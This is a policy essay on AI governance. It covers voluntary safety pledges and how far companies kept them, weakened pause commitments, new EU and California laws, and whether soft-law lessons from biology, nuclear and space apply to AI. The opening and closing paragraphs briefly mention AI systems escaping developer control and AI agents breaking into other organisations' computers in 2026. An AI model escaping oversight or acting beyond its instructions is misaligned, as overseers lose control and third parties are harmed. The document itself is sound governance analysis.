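Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states adopted a treaty that requires a country to immediately notify any others that a serious release of radiation may affect, and to give the time, place and nature of the accident. Neighbours can measure radiation themselves, so a country can rarely hide a release for long. By contrast, an AI system that briefly escapes its developer's control may leave no trace abroad.

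The two governments also have reasons to stay silent. Describing an incident could reveal how capable a model is, and Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up" because the United States was ahead. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. American officials can also pass on only what they know, and in October the US task force had just begun to plan protocols for companies to warn their own government of breaches.

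### What comes from earlier fields and what only looks similar

The AI texts draw on one another. The G7 governments stated that the Hiroshima code builds on the OECD principles. The Paris signatories named the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork for their declaration. They also cited a G7 meeting at Évian, a UN Security Council session and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The last is probably the recent appeal for stronger human oversight. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that leaders from more than twenty countries issued that appeal on 21 September and that France did not sign it.

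The forerunners on the Paris list all concern AI. The signatories do not mention the WHO's framework, the export-control groups or the Pall Mall Process. Their only explicit link to an older field is a promise to build on existing arrangements for responding to cybersecurity incidents.

France nevertheless has experience with the older model. In 2018, also at the Paris Peace Forum, Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which governments, companies and civil-society groups could all join. His government also co-leads the Pall Mall Process, whose latest conference took place two days after the AI meeting. The Paris Call very likely had some influence on the AI declaration, which has the same host, a similar name and a similarly mixed list of signatories, though the declaration does not acknowledge any. The United States stayed out of the Paris Call at first but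 joined in 2021, which suggests that absence from the AI declaration need not be permanent.

One idea in AI governance has a clearly documented origin in biology. In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, which require stricter precautions as a model becomes more dangerous, and said it had loosely modelled them on the American biosafety levels for laboratories. The Seoul commitments then called for every signatory to have a framework that ties precautions to risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had their own frameworks by then, so biosafety probably influenced the commitments indirectly. The borrowing is also incomplete, because AI companies write their own levels, whereas a laboratory's biosafety level follows from public guidance on the organism and the work.

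The UN's AI panel follows the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in producing reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Diplomats and researchers often cited the IPCC when they proposed a similar body for AI. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but the AI panel's members do not need that approval. They can therefore work faster, but governments may find it easier to ignore conclusions that they never accepted.

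Other similarities are probably coincidence or common sense. The confidential reporting channels in Paris match the WHO's advice on life-science research, but companies and public agencies in many fields have such channels. The four layers in the White House text look most like financial auditing, where a company has internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. No public account of the negotiations names a model for them. If finance was the model, the text omits an important part of it, the public regulator that oversees the outside auditors of listed American companies and inspects their work.

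AI governance has also influenced the governance of biology. The WHO's 2022 framework for the life sciences drew on its 2021 guidance on the ethics and governance of AI in health. That guidance called for transparency, accountability and inclusiveness, which are all among the framework's nine values. Similar wording in a later AI text may therefore come from a vocabulary that both fields already shared.

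## Whether AI pledges are kept, and what law has been built on them

The joint commitment that six companies signed in Washington in September 2026 followed eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. Apple added its name to those in July 2024. Researchers have since assessed these companies, the signatories of the Seoul commitments, and the companies that answered the Hiroshima questionnaire. They can rarely see inside a company, so they mostly grade what it has chosen to publish.

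### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The White House text included no test for whether a company had kept a commitment, so the researchers used the text's wording to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

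The companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 per cent, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all scored above 70 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score | A detail behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither received full marks |
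| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported their models' capabilities |
| Research societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All belonged to a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an agreement to share non-public information with the US government |
| Red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
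| Use AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | 17% or 23% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues give two figures for model weights. The gap between them equals the effect of giving Palantir full marks instead of zero. Their text lists Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero, so the lower figure is probably right.

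Some of the marks were easy to earn. Half of the companies received full marks for labelling audio and visual content although they developed no models that produce it. Excluding that commitment lowers the average to about 47 per cent. Every company reported what its models can do, but a company that wants customers would do so anyway. In Raustiala's terms, this is compliance with little sign of effectiveness. Vague wording also made marks easier to earn. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

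In other respects the scores may be too low, because an undisclosed practice counts as absent. A company might guard its model weights very well and have good security reasons for not disclosing how. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could in principle keep the other seven and score badly on all of them. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker.

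The 2023 text was also narrower than the scoring suggests. The first seven companies' promises covered models more powerful than any then on the market, while later signatories' promises covered models more powerful than their own best one. A company that released nothing stronger could argue that the promises did not apply to it. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by judging each company on its flagship model, which is a reasonable measure of conduct but stricter than the text. Some promises hardly fitted the company that made them, as when a firm that mostly does not develop models promised to protect model weights.

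The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September. These differences do not show that membership or early signing improved anyone's conduct, because the selection bias that affects other voluntary schemes applies here too. The researchers suspect that the promises fitted the first signatories' existing business practices better.

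### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because anyone can look for the framework online. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including the three Chinese signatories, as having broken their commitment.

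Ten of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul had published a framework, as had two of the four that joined later. The other two still had nothing online ten months after the deadline, though the later signatories may have had little time to meet it. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added names to the list on 7 February 2025, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, gives the deadline as 10 February.

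A published framework can still lack the risk thresholds and halting conditions that the signatories promised in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 documents. Nine set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that call for new precautions), nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight do so for halting development. Only six companies appear on all three lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. At the end of 2025, therefore, fewer than a third of the signatories had published a framework with all three elements.

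### What the frameworks commit companies to

The French non-profit SaferAI examined the same 12 documents more closely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scoring them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

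Stelling and colleagues graded written promises, whereas the White House study by Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of conduct. A company with an ambitious document that nobody follows would therefore score better than one with careful engineers and a short document. The standard is partly SaferAI's own, because the criteria come from an earlier paper led by one of Stelling's co-authors. Aviation reached its present practices after decades of accidents, so a young industry would probably score low.

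Comparing the companies with one another avoids that objection. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, which covers questions such as who owns a risk, who audits the controls and who can overrule management. The best governance provisions together score 75 per cent, while the median is 20 per cent. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt these without waiting for new research. For risk analysis, the best provisions together score only 39 per cent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that suitable methods may not exist yet.

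Many of the frameworks' promises also let the company's leaders decide whether to act. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as a pause in development, so an outsider cannot easily show that a company has broken such a promise. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference.

Outsiders have done little checking of the frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this to the fact that the frameworks are new, public information is scarce and there are no standardised audits. It still describes the frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations now use for AI.

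### The Hiroshima reports and their second version

The Hiroshima questionnaire gives researchers answers in a common format. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 organisations answered it in the first round. Reviewers found the answers general, uneven in scope, and hard to compare or verify.

The OECD released a second version in May 2026. It replaces open-ended questions with structured ones and has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications on them or deploy them. It also asks about systemic risks and about AI agents, which act with little supervision. But it does not ask which risks a company faces or which precaution deals with which risk, so a company could answer every question about its risk management without naming any risk.

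That omission matters because companies seldom link their precautions to particular risks unprompted. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 71 described some precaution against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it addressed. Among the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85 per cent acknowledged the risk of discrimination and only 15 per cent the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The sample leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not publicly traded, so these percentages are weak evidence about the companies whose pledges matter most.

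### When a company rewrites its pledge

Defenders of soft law value it because drafters can revise it quickly, but a company that writes its own pledge can also revise it to require less. Under the Seoul commitments, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories may change their approaches as the science develops, provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. Outsiders can therefore check whether a company explained a revision, though this is a modest test.

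By that test, some revisions did poorly. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards. In the August version it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. It also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it might do so. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold by an example, AI that doubles the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. The company's next version refers only to a substantial acceleration over historical rates. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though they note that a company might loosen its public text while tightening its internal practice.

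In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety precautions to the capabilities of its models. Earlier versions had promised that the company would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

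The reasoning behind such a condition is that a pause by one company achieves little if others carry on. The most cautious developer would fall behind, and the models that reached the market would come from companies with weaker safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum made a similar argument in 2025, warning that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage against less careful competitors. The earlier version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, on the ground that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

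The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, graded companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) on evidence up to 3 June. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic still received the highest grade, a C+.

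Promises that depend on what competitors do are worrying because the risk they allow can grow with each release. Google DeepMind's current framework lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk to what competitors already offer. If every developer followed this rule, and each release could be 5 per cent riskier than the riskiest model already available, the accepted risk would double after 15 releases without any company breaking its own rule. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but accepted risk could not grow this way under a fixed threshold.

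A promise to pause only with a clear lead would also lapse when several companies are close together, which is when they feel the strongest pressure to cut corners. On the other hand, a promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives little protection and may mislead governments into thinking they need not act. Anthropic's argument identifies a real weakness in unilateral pledges. But Anthropic also in effect concedes that a voluntary pause by one company cannot be relied on in a close race, which supports the case for binding rules on every developer.

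Anthropic's revision meets the Seoul standard for disclosure, since the company published its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues cite it as evidence that companies can revise their frameworks openly. It is less clear whether the revision is consistent with the rest of the Seoul text. A company that continues because a competitor is close seems to depart from the promise to stop when a risk is intolerable. But the clause on changing approaches covers all eight Seoul commitments, including the promise to stop. On a generous reading, it allows a signatory to rewrite almost anything as long as it explains why.

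### From company policies to statutes

Legislators were turning some AI promises into law while companies were loosening others. METR proposed the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first company tried one out that September. The Seoul signatories took up the idea in May 2024, and by the end of 2025 both the European Union and California had written it into their rules. The move from voluntary policy to law took about two years, compared with 15 years between the first DNA screening protocol and a federal funding condition.

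The EU's AI Act places binding legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice, which requires it to give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

California's Senate Bill 53 directly requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models, including those it uses only internally. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues caution that what would count as a violation remains unclear.

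| Duty | Voluntary forerunner | EU rules | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a safety framework | Company policies from 2023, then the Seoul commitments | Signatories of the code supply one to the EU AI Office | Large frontier developers must publish theirs and comply with it |
| Set risk thresholds | Present in nine of the 12 policies that METR compared | Measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached | The framework describes how the company defines and assesses its thresholds |
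| Report serious incidents to an authority | Little; two of the 16 White House signatories had an agreement to share non-public information with the US government | Report to the EU AI Office | Report to a state agency |

The first two duties clearly began as voluntary practice. Several companies had published capability thresholds before legislators took up the idea, and METR sets extracts from the company policies beside the matching passages of the EU code and the Californian statute. Before California legislated, some commenters quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report to the state, listed safety reports, responsible scaling frameworks and red-teaming among companies' existing practices.

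California also made part of the Seoul clause on revision legally binding. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification. An unexplained revision of the kind that Stelling and colleagues criticised in 2025 could now break the law if it affected the framework the company had published under the statute.

The new duty to report incidents to the authorities draws less on earlier pledges. Several commenters on the California report objected that it did not define basic terms like "incident" and "harm", which suggests that no settled practice existed to copy. Saeri and colleagues note that reports to the Californian agency are not public, so after an event such as the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, outsiders would still depend on the developer or the victim to tell them what happened. Officials would have the information sooner, but outsiders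 could not use it to check whether a company had kept its pledges.

Legal enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. If the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers will prefer "may" to "will" and a general description to a number. The EU code limits this by requiring measurable tiers. California lets each developer choose its thresholds, as the Seoul signatories did, so a vague framework may carry less legal risk than a precise one.

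Events in the first half of 2026 fit that concern but do not prove it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. It also said the frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The new documents were longer but contained weaker promises to stop. Competition alone could explain the weaker promises, and Anthropic's stated change of policy concerned competitors, so it is unclear what part legal liability played.

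### Do pledges without follow-up work?

When Canada signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its content. But he objected that without regulators and people to follow up, such a text "will never work" because "it hasn't worked before."

If "work" means that companies do what they promised, the record mostly supports him. Eight of 20 Seoul signatories had not published a proper framework ten months after the deadline, though publishing a document is one of the easiest promises to keep. Nobody penalised them. On the White House commitments, companies did best where the market already rewarded the conduct or the promise hardly applied to them, and worst on rewarding people who report flaws and on securing model weights. Several companies weakened their promise to pause, the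 one that could have hurt their business most.

The pledges may still have had some effect. Twelve companies published frameworks, most of them after Seoul. Some might have written one anyway, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had, but it is less obvious why Naver or G42 would have. The frameworks also made later retreats visible. Critics could see where xAI replaced "would" with "may" only because it had published both versions.

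The pledges' clearest achievement was to give legislators material for laws. In 2023, a legislator who wanted to regulate severe risks from AI had no agreed standard for what developers should document. By 2025 there were a dozen published frameworks to draw on, and industry could hardly call such a framework impractical. This supports the view that soft law prepares for hard law, at least for duties to document and disclose. It does not show that the law would have come later or been worse without the pledges.

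Saeri and colleagues' comparison with climate reporting supports both sides. Companies first reported their emissions inconsistently. A voluntary framework published in 2017 gave them a common format, which standard-setters later built into mandatory rules. The measured cut in emissions, however, followed a legal duty. After the United Kingdom made reporting compulsory for listed companies, their emissions fell by about 8 per cent relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe.

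So far, AI law has made binding the parts of the pledges that companies found easiest to accept. Most frontier developers had already written a framework when California required one. Developers still largely set their own limits on what they may build, and when a regulator can enforce only what a company has promised, enforcement depends on the quality of the promise. A fine of $1 million is also small for a company that spends billions on training models. Martin-Bariteau's criticism therefore applies to some extent to the new statutes as well.

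Wang and colleagues propose a simple improvement that would not need a statute. Six months after making a commitment, each company would publish a report on what it had done to meet each part and which changes it had made because of the commitment. Researchers could then begin to distinguish changes the commitment caused from things the company would have done anyway. None of the deadlines announced for the White House commitments of September 2026 is for such a report.

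## Whether the differences between AI and earlier technologies defeat the transfer

People who propose international rules for AI often model them on those of an older field. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas object that most proposals for new AI institutions rest on fairly light analogies, and warn that designers may copy an institution that doesn't suit AI. Writing out the argument behind an analogy makes it easier to test.

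### The argument for transfer

The case for carrying soft law over to AI has four premises:

1. AI poses much the same problem as earlier dual-use technologies. It can help and harm, it changes faster than statutes do, and private actors hold much of the expertise.
2. In the earlier fields, soft law changed what people did or prepared the way for rules that did.
3. It worked through features that drafters can reproduce, such as general principles, regular revision, broad participation, and pressure from funders, buyers and regulators.
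4. The conditions that let those features work also hold for AI.

If all four are true, soft law should do roughly as much for AI as it has done elsewhere.

AI resembles earlier technologies fairly closely. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that some biotechnology is already dual-use, easy to spread and highly destructive. They are replying to Henry Kissinger and his co-authors, who claimed that no earlier technology had combined all three traits.

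The evidence that soft law worked elsewhere is mixed. DNA screening and satellite disposal improved, but funders and regulators added penalties during the same period. Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention have revealed little about violators. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that soft law sometimes helps, mostly where somebody has leverage.

Critics of the transfer mainly dispute that AI meets the conditions soft law needs to work. Drafters must be able to revise a text in time, someone must control something the actors need, and outsiders must be able to see what the actors do. Cheating must bring only modest gains, and the world must be able to survive a few cheats. AI differs from the earlier technologies on each of these points.

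### Speed: three doublings a year

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the length of task that leading AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months. If a committee finished a text when AI systems could do one-hour tasks, at that rate they could do eight-hour tasks a year later (three doublings) and tasks of about 33,000 hours, or 16 years of full-time work, after five years (15 doublings).

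The usual revision intervals fit the pace of AI badly. If measured capability kept doubling every four months, the Wassenaar members' yearly cycle would span three doublings, and the five years that the stem cell society and the OECD have taken between revisions would span 15. Nobody knows whether the trend will last five years, and the measure tracks capability rather than risk, so a small advance in virology could matter more than several doublings in office work.

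Treaties are usually even slower. Villalobos and Maas point out that the Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention it was meant to make specific, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The Montreal Protocol is the exception, taking effect four months after its parent convention. Slowness is therefore a stronger objection to most binding agreements than to guidelines.

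In *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance*, Johnson and Bowman (2021) accept that AI outpaces regulators and conclude that governments should start now, because a workable framework will need several rounds of revision. Drafters can also tie a duty to what a model can do instead of reviewing the text on a fixed date. A rule that requires stronger security once a model gives real help with a biological weapon need not change each time a better model appears. Many companies' safety frameworks already contain capability thresholds.

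A threshold works only while somebody can test whether a model has crossed it, and the tests go out of date. Under most frameworks, the company also makes that judgment about its own model. These are reasons to update the tests continually and involve outsiders in them, but they don't show that a voluntary text must fail.

### Ownership: companies that need no grants

Funders and journals have leverage over most biologists but little over a frontier AI developer, which pays for its own research and can announce a model on its website. Emery-Xu and colleagues see the same weakness in the Asilomar approach, which relies on professional incentives and cannot restrain experts who respond to other ones. A later Asilomar conference, on beneficial AI, closely imitated the 1975 meeting but produced only principles, with no concrete measures to contain risks.

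Employees have some influence over AI companies. After thousands of Google staff protested against a Pentagon programme that could have improved the targeting of drone strikes, the company let the project lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, a promise it withdrew in 2025. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Microsoft and Google dismissed members of their AI ethics teams as competition intensified. They expect professional solidarity to give way when nations compete, as it did in 1914, when workers who had marched for international solidarity in May turned out to support their emperor three months later.

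However, concentrated ownership gives governments leverage that they lack in biology. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, and a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. A government can attach conditions to chips much as a funder attaches them to grants. Companies must also obey courts in a way that states need not, and even countries with weak AI industries can impose billion-dollar fines on multinationals. A regulator of frontier AI also has only a few companies to watch, whereas the DNA market has many small suppliers.

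This leverage is strongest before a model's release. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that software is easy to copy or steal and that a model costs very little to run once someone has paid for its training. If a developer publishes a model's weights, controlling the developer no longer controls the users. Governments may also take over more AI development as they recognise its military value, and they would be much harder to fine than private developers.

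In biology, the pressure to comply came from funders and journals. Because ownership in AI is concentrated, it comes instead from chip suppliers, large buyers and licensing authorities, most of which are governments or act under government rules. AI soft law may therefore depend on being made binding earlier than biology's did.

### Observability: what an inspector can see

The table gives a rough comparison of what outsiders can learn about each activity.

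| Activity | Visible without permission | Visible with access | Still hard to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in a biological laboratory | The building and any published research | Equipment, stocks and records | Whether work on a pathogen is for a vaccine or a weapon |
| Launching and disposing of a satellite | The launch and the later orbit | The design and the fuel reserve | Why the operator made a manoeuvre |
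| Training an AI model | Large data centres | The number of chips and the records of their use | What the finished model can do |

Inspectors can count chips, but the count does not show what the chips are used for. Gan (2026) explains in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a developer can use the same chips to serve customers, train a stronger model or do safety research. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has can estimate the largest model it could train, but needs the company's records to find out whether it is training a model that large.

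*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security agreements and concludes that verification is essential. The first START treaty, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, let each side keep inspectors at certain facilities around the clock, and these inspectors could look into any vehicle or container large enough to hold a treaty-limited item. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, it took defectors to expose the Soviet weapons programme.

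States may resist this much access to AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that inspecting explosives does not make them less useful, but a cyber weapon is of little use once the other side knows how it works. They also observe that international nuclear inspections apply mostly to regional powers and that the great powers have not accepted anything so invasive. The START inspections are a partial counterexample, but they covered missiles and warheads, which a state can reveal without making them useless.

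Voluntary arrangements can still help outsiders learn more. Iran's secret nuclear work became public in 2002 because an opposition group revealed it, and inspectors then confirmed the violation. In the Soviet case, too, people spoke up before any inspector found the evidence. The confidential reporting channels that governments promised in the Paris Declaration could bring similar information to light in AI, if employees trust them.

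AI is probably no harder to observe than biology. A secret biological weapons laboratory can be small, while frontier AI training currently needs a large site that uses a lot of power. But biology is where soft law has been weakest at catching deliberate violators, so the comparison is not very reassuring.

### Rivalry: when breaking a pledge pays

An actor that cares only about its own gain will break a pledge if

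*gain from breaking it > chance of detection × penalty*.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer can earn an extra $200 million by skipping promised tests and releasing a model three months early. It has a 25 per cent chance of being found out, which would lead to $100 million in fines and lost customers. The expected penalty is $25 million, so the developer skips the tests.

If a developer stood to gain $200 million from a violation and faced a $100 million penalty, better monitoring alone would not deter it, because the gain would exceed the penalty even if detection were certain. At a 25 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $800 million. By the same reasoning, California's $1 million fine could by itself deter only violations worth less than $1 million.

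The formula leaves out people who keep promises because they think they should. It also treats the gain as fixed, although the gain depends on what rivals do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

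Fernández Domingos and Han expected a higher maximum risk to make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they also found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who had fallen behind also chose it more often than those who were ahead.

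These later findings need a fresh test, and company boards may behave differently from participants in a game. If the findings hold up, companies will find it easier to keep a pledge when they can see that their rivals are keeping theirs. Public reports in a common format would then be useful even without a penalty, provided the companies believe what their rivals report.

### A model of pledges with sanctions

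*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study voluntary pledges that developers are punished for breaking. Two teams race for a large prize. A careful team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while a careless team pays nothing and moves faster, at speed *s*. If a careless team wins, it loses all its benefits with probability *p*. In a simulated population of 100, teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

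When the risk *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, the teams do better collectively by skipping precautions. Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), they learn to take precautions without any rule. In between, they would all gain from taking precautions but learn to skip them. With *s* = 1.5, this dilemma arises at risks from about 33 to 78 per cent.

Han and colleagues then let each pair of teams agree to be safe. The pledge counts only if both teams accept it. If a team breaks it, the other team or an institution punishes that team by slowing it down. A team that refuses to pledge can take risks without punishment. When risks are low, teams that openly refuse the pledge come to dominate. At the lower end of the dilemma range, teams that pledge and punish violators win. These teams also skip precautions when the other side refuses to pledge, so refusing brings no advantage.

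The study compares pledges with a system that punishes all unsafe conduct, whether or not anyone made a pledge. When punishment is strong, that system discourages risk-taking even where taking risks would benefit everyone. Adding pledges avoids this and also reduces unsafe conduct in much of the dilemma range.

Han and colleagues did not test pledges without sanctions, so their model does not directly show that pledges work better with sanctions, but two of its results suggest that they do. Teams that pledge and then cheat can survive when punishment is inefficient, and weaker punishment by an institution gives weaker results in the dilemma range. Removing punishment altogether therefore seems unlikely to improve the results.

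The model also assumes that violations are discovered and that only the careless team loses its benefits in a disaster. Neither assumption fits the most serious AI risks. In the abstract of the journal version, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) write that binding commitments backed by sanctions go beyond the classic view of soft law and are closer to regulation enforced by law. The study is therefore better evidence for attaching penalties to voluntary pledges than for relying on pledges alone.

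### Why detection has to come in time

Penalties between states may come too late. Gan models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier development, one of them six months behind the other. Either may continue in secret, and discovering this helps the other only if it still has time to restart its own programme before the cheating country gains a decisive lead.

At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because most of its progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so by month 24 a secret programme could catch up in less than six months.

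As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. At some point the monitoring costs more than one of them gains from cooperating. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. Gan calls the figures illustrative, and they depend on assumptions about how much each country values the pause. For comparison, a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the United States and China pause for five years.

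The dates are less certain than the general lesson, which is that an agreement that never changes becomes weaker as computing power grows. The parties must therefore limit the number of chips, make monitoring cheaper or respond faster. No existing voluntary AI text provides for inspections that could begin this process.

Verification could also make cheating less attractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concedes that states might find it easier to abandon a verified agreement suddenly, but argues that the first state to leave may gain a smaller advantage than under other kinds of agreement. States would also have more to lose by leaving if the agreement greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe.

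### Severity: one failure among twenty developers

A voluntary regime can work well even if a few people ignore it. If 95 per cent of satellite operators dispose of their satellites properly, space is much safer than if none do. A single AI failure might do far more harm than a piece of debris, in which case the few who ignore the rules matter much more.

In an example with invented figures, 20 developers pose independent risks. A careful developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a careless one has a 5 per cent chance.

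| Careful developers | Careless developers | Chance of at least one catastrophe in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 64% |
| 1 | 19 | 62% |
| 19 | 1 | 7% |
| 20 | 0 | 2% |

A pledge that 19 of the 20 companies keep removes most of the risk. The remaining 7 per cent chance of catastrophe is still far too high, and the one company that breaks the pledge causes most of it. The first two rows show why a single developer sees little point in restraint while everyone else is careless.

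*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with an AI race. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of success exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage if it fails and *I* is a fixed cost. This threshold rises with the damage a war would do, so fear of war deters attack. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting does not make a catastrophe any less likely, because the rival may cause it anyway. *D* therefore drops out of the calculation, and even an enormous expected disaster does not deter either side from deploying first.

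This conclusion assumes that waiting achieves nothing. That assumption is nearly true for the lone careful developer in the table, but not for the twentieth company when the other 19 are already careful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) starts from the view that a race is dangerous even for its winner, which gives every leading nation a reason to avoid one. It treats cooperation with limited, agreed verification as realistic if governments come to understand that danger. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether each side can be confident that holding back will lead others to do the same.

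Soft law may build some of that confidence, for instance by giving governments a shared account of the risks, but it cannot force the last company that refuses to comply. This limit is tolerable when the world could absorb the harm, as with a biased hiring system that its owner can correct. When the harm could be catastrophic, the same limit is a strong reason to want a binding rule that covers every developer.

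### Agency: systems that act outside their instructions

Every text discussed so far addresses people and organisations, on the assumption that they control the technology. An AI system can do things nobody told it to do, as when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. A developer might keep every promise about testing and disclosure and still be responsible for a system that causes harm.

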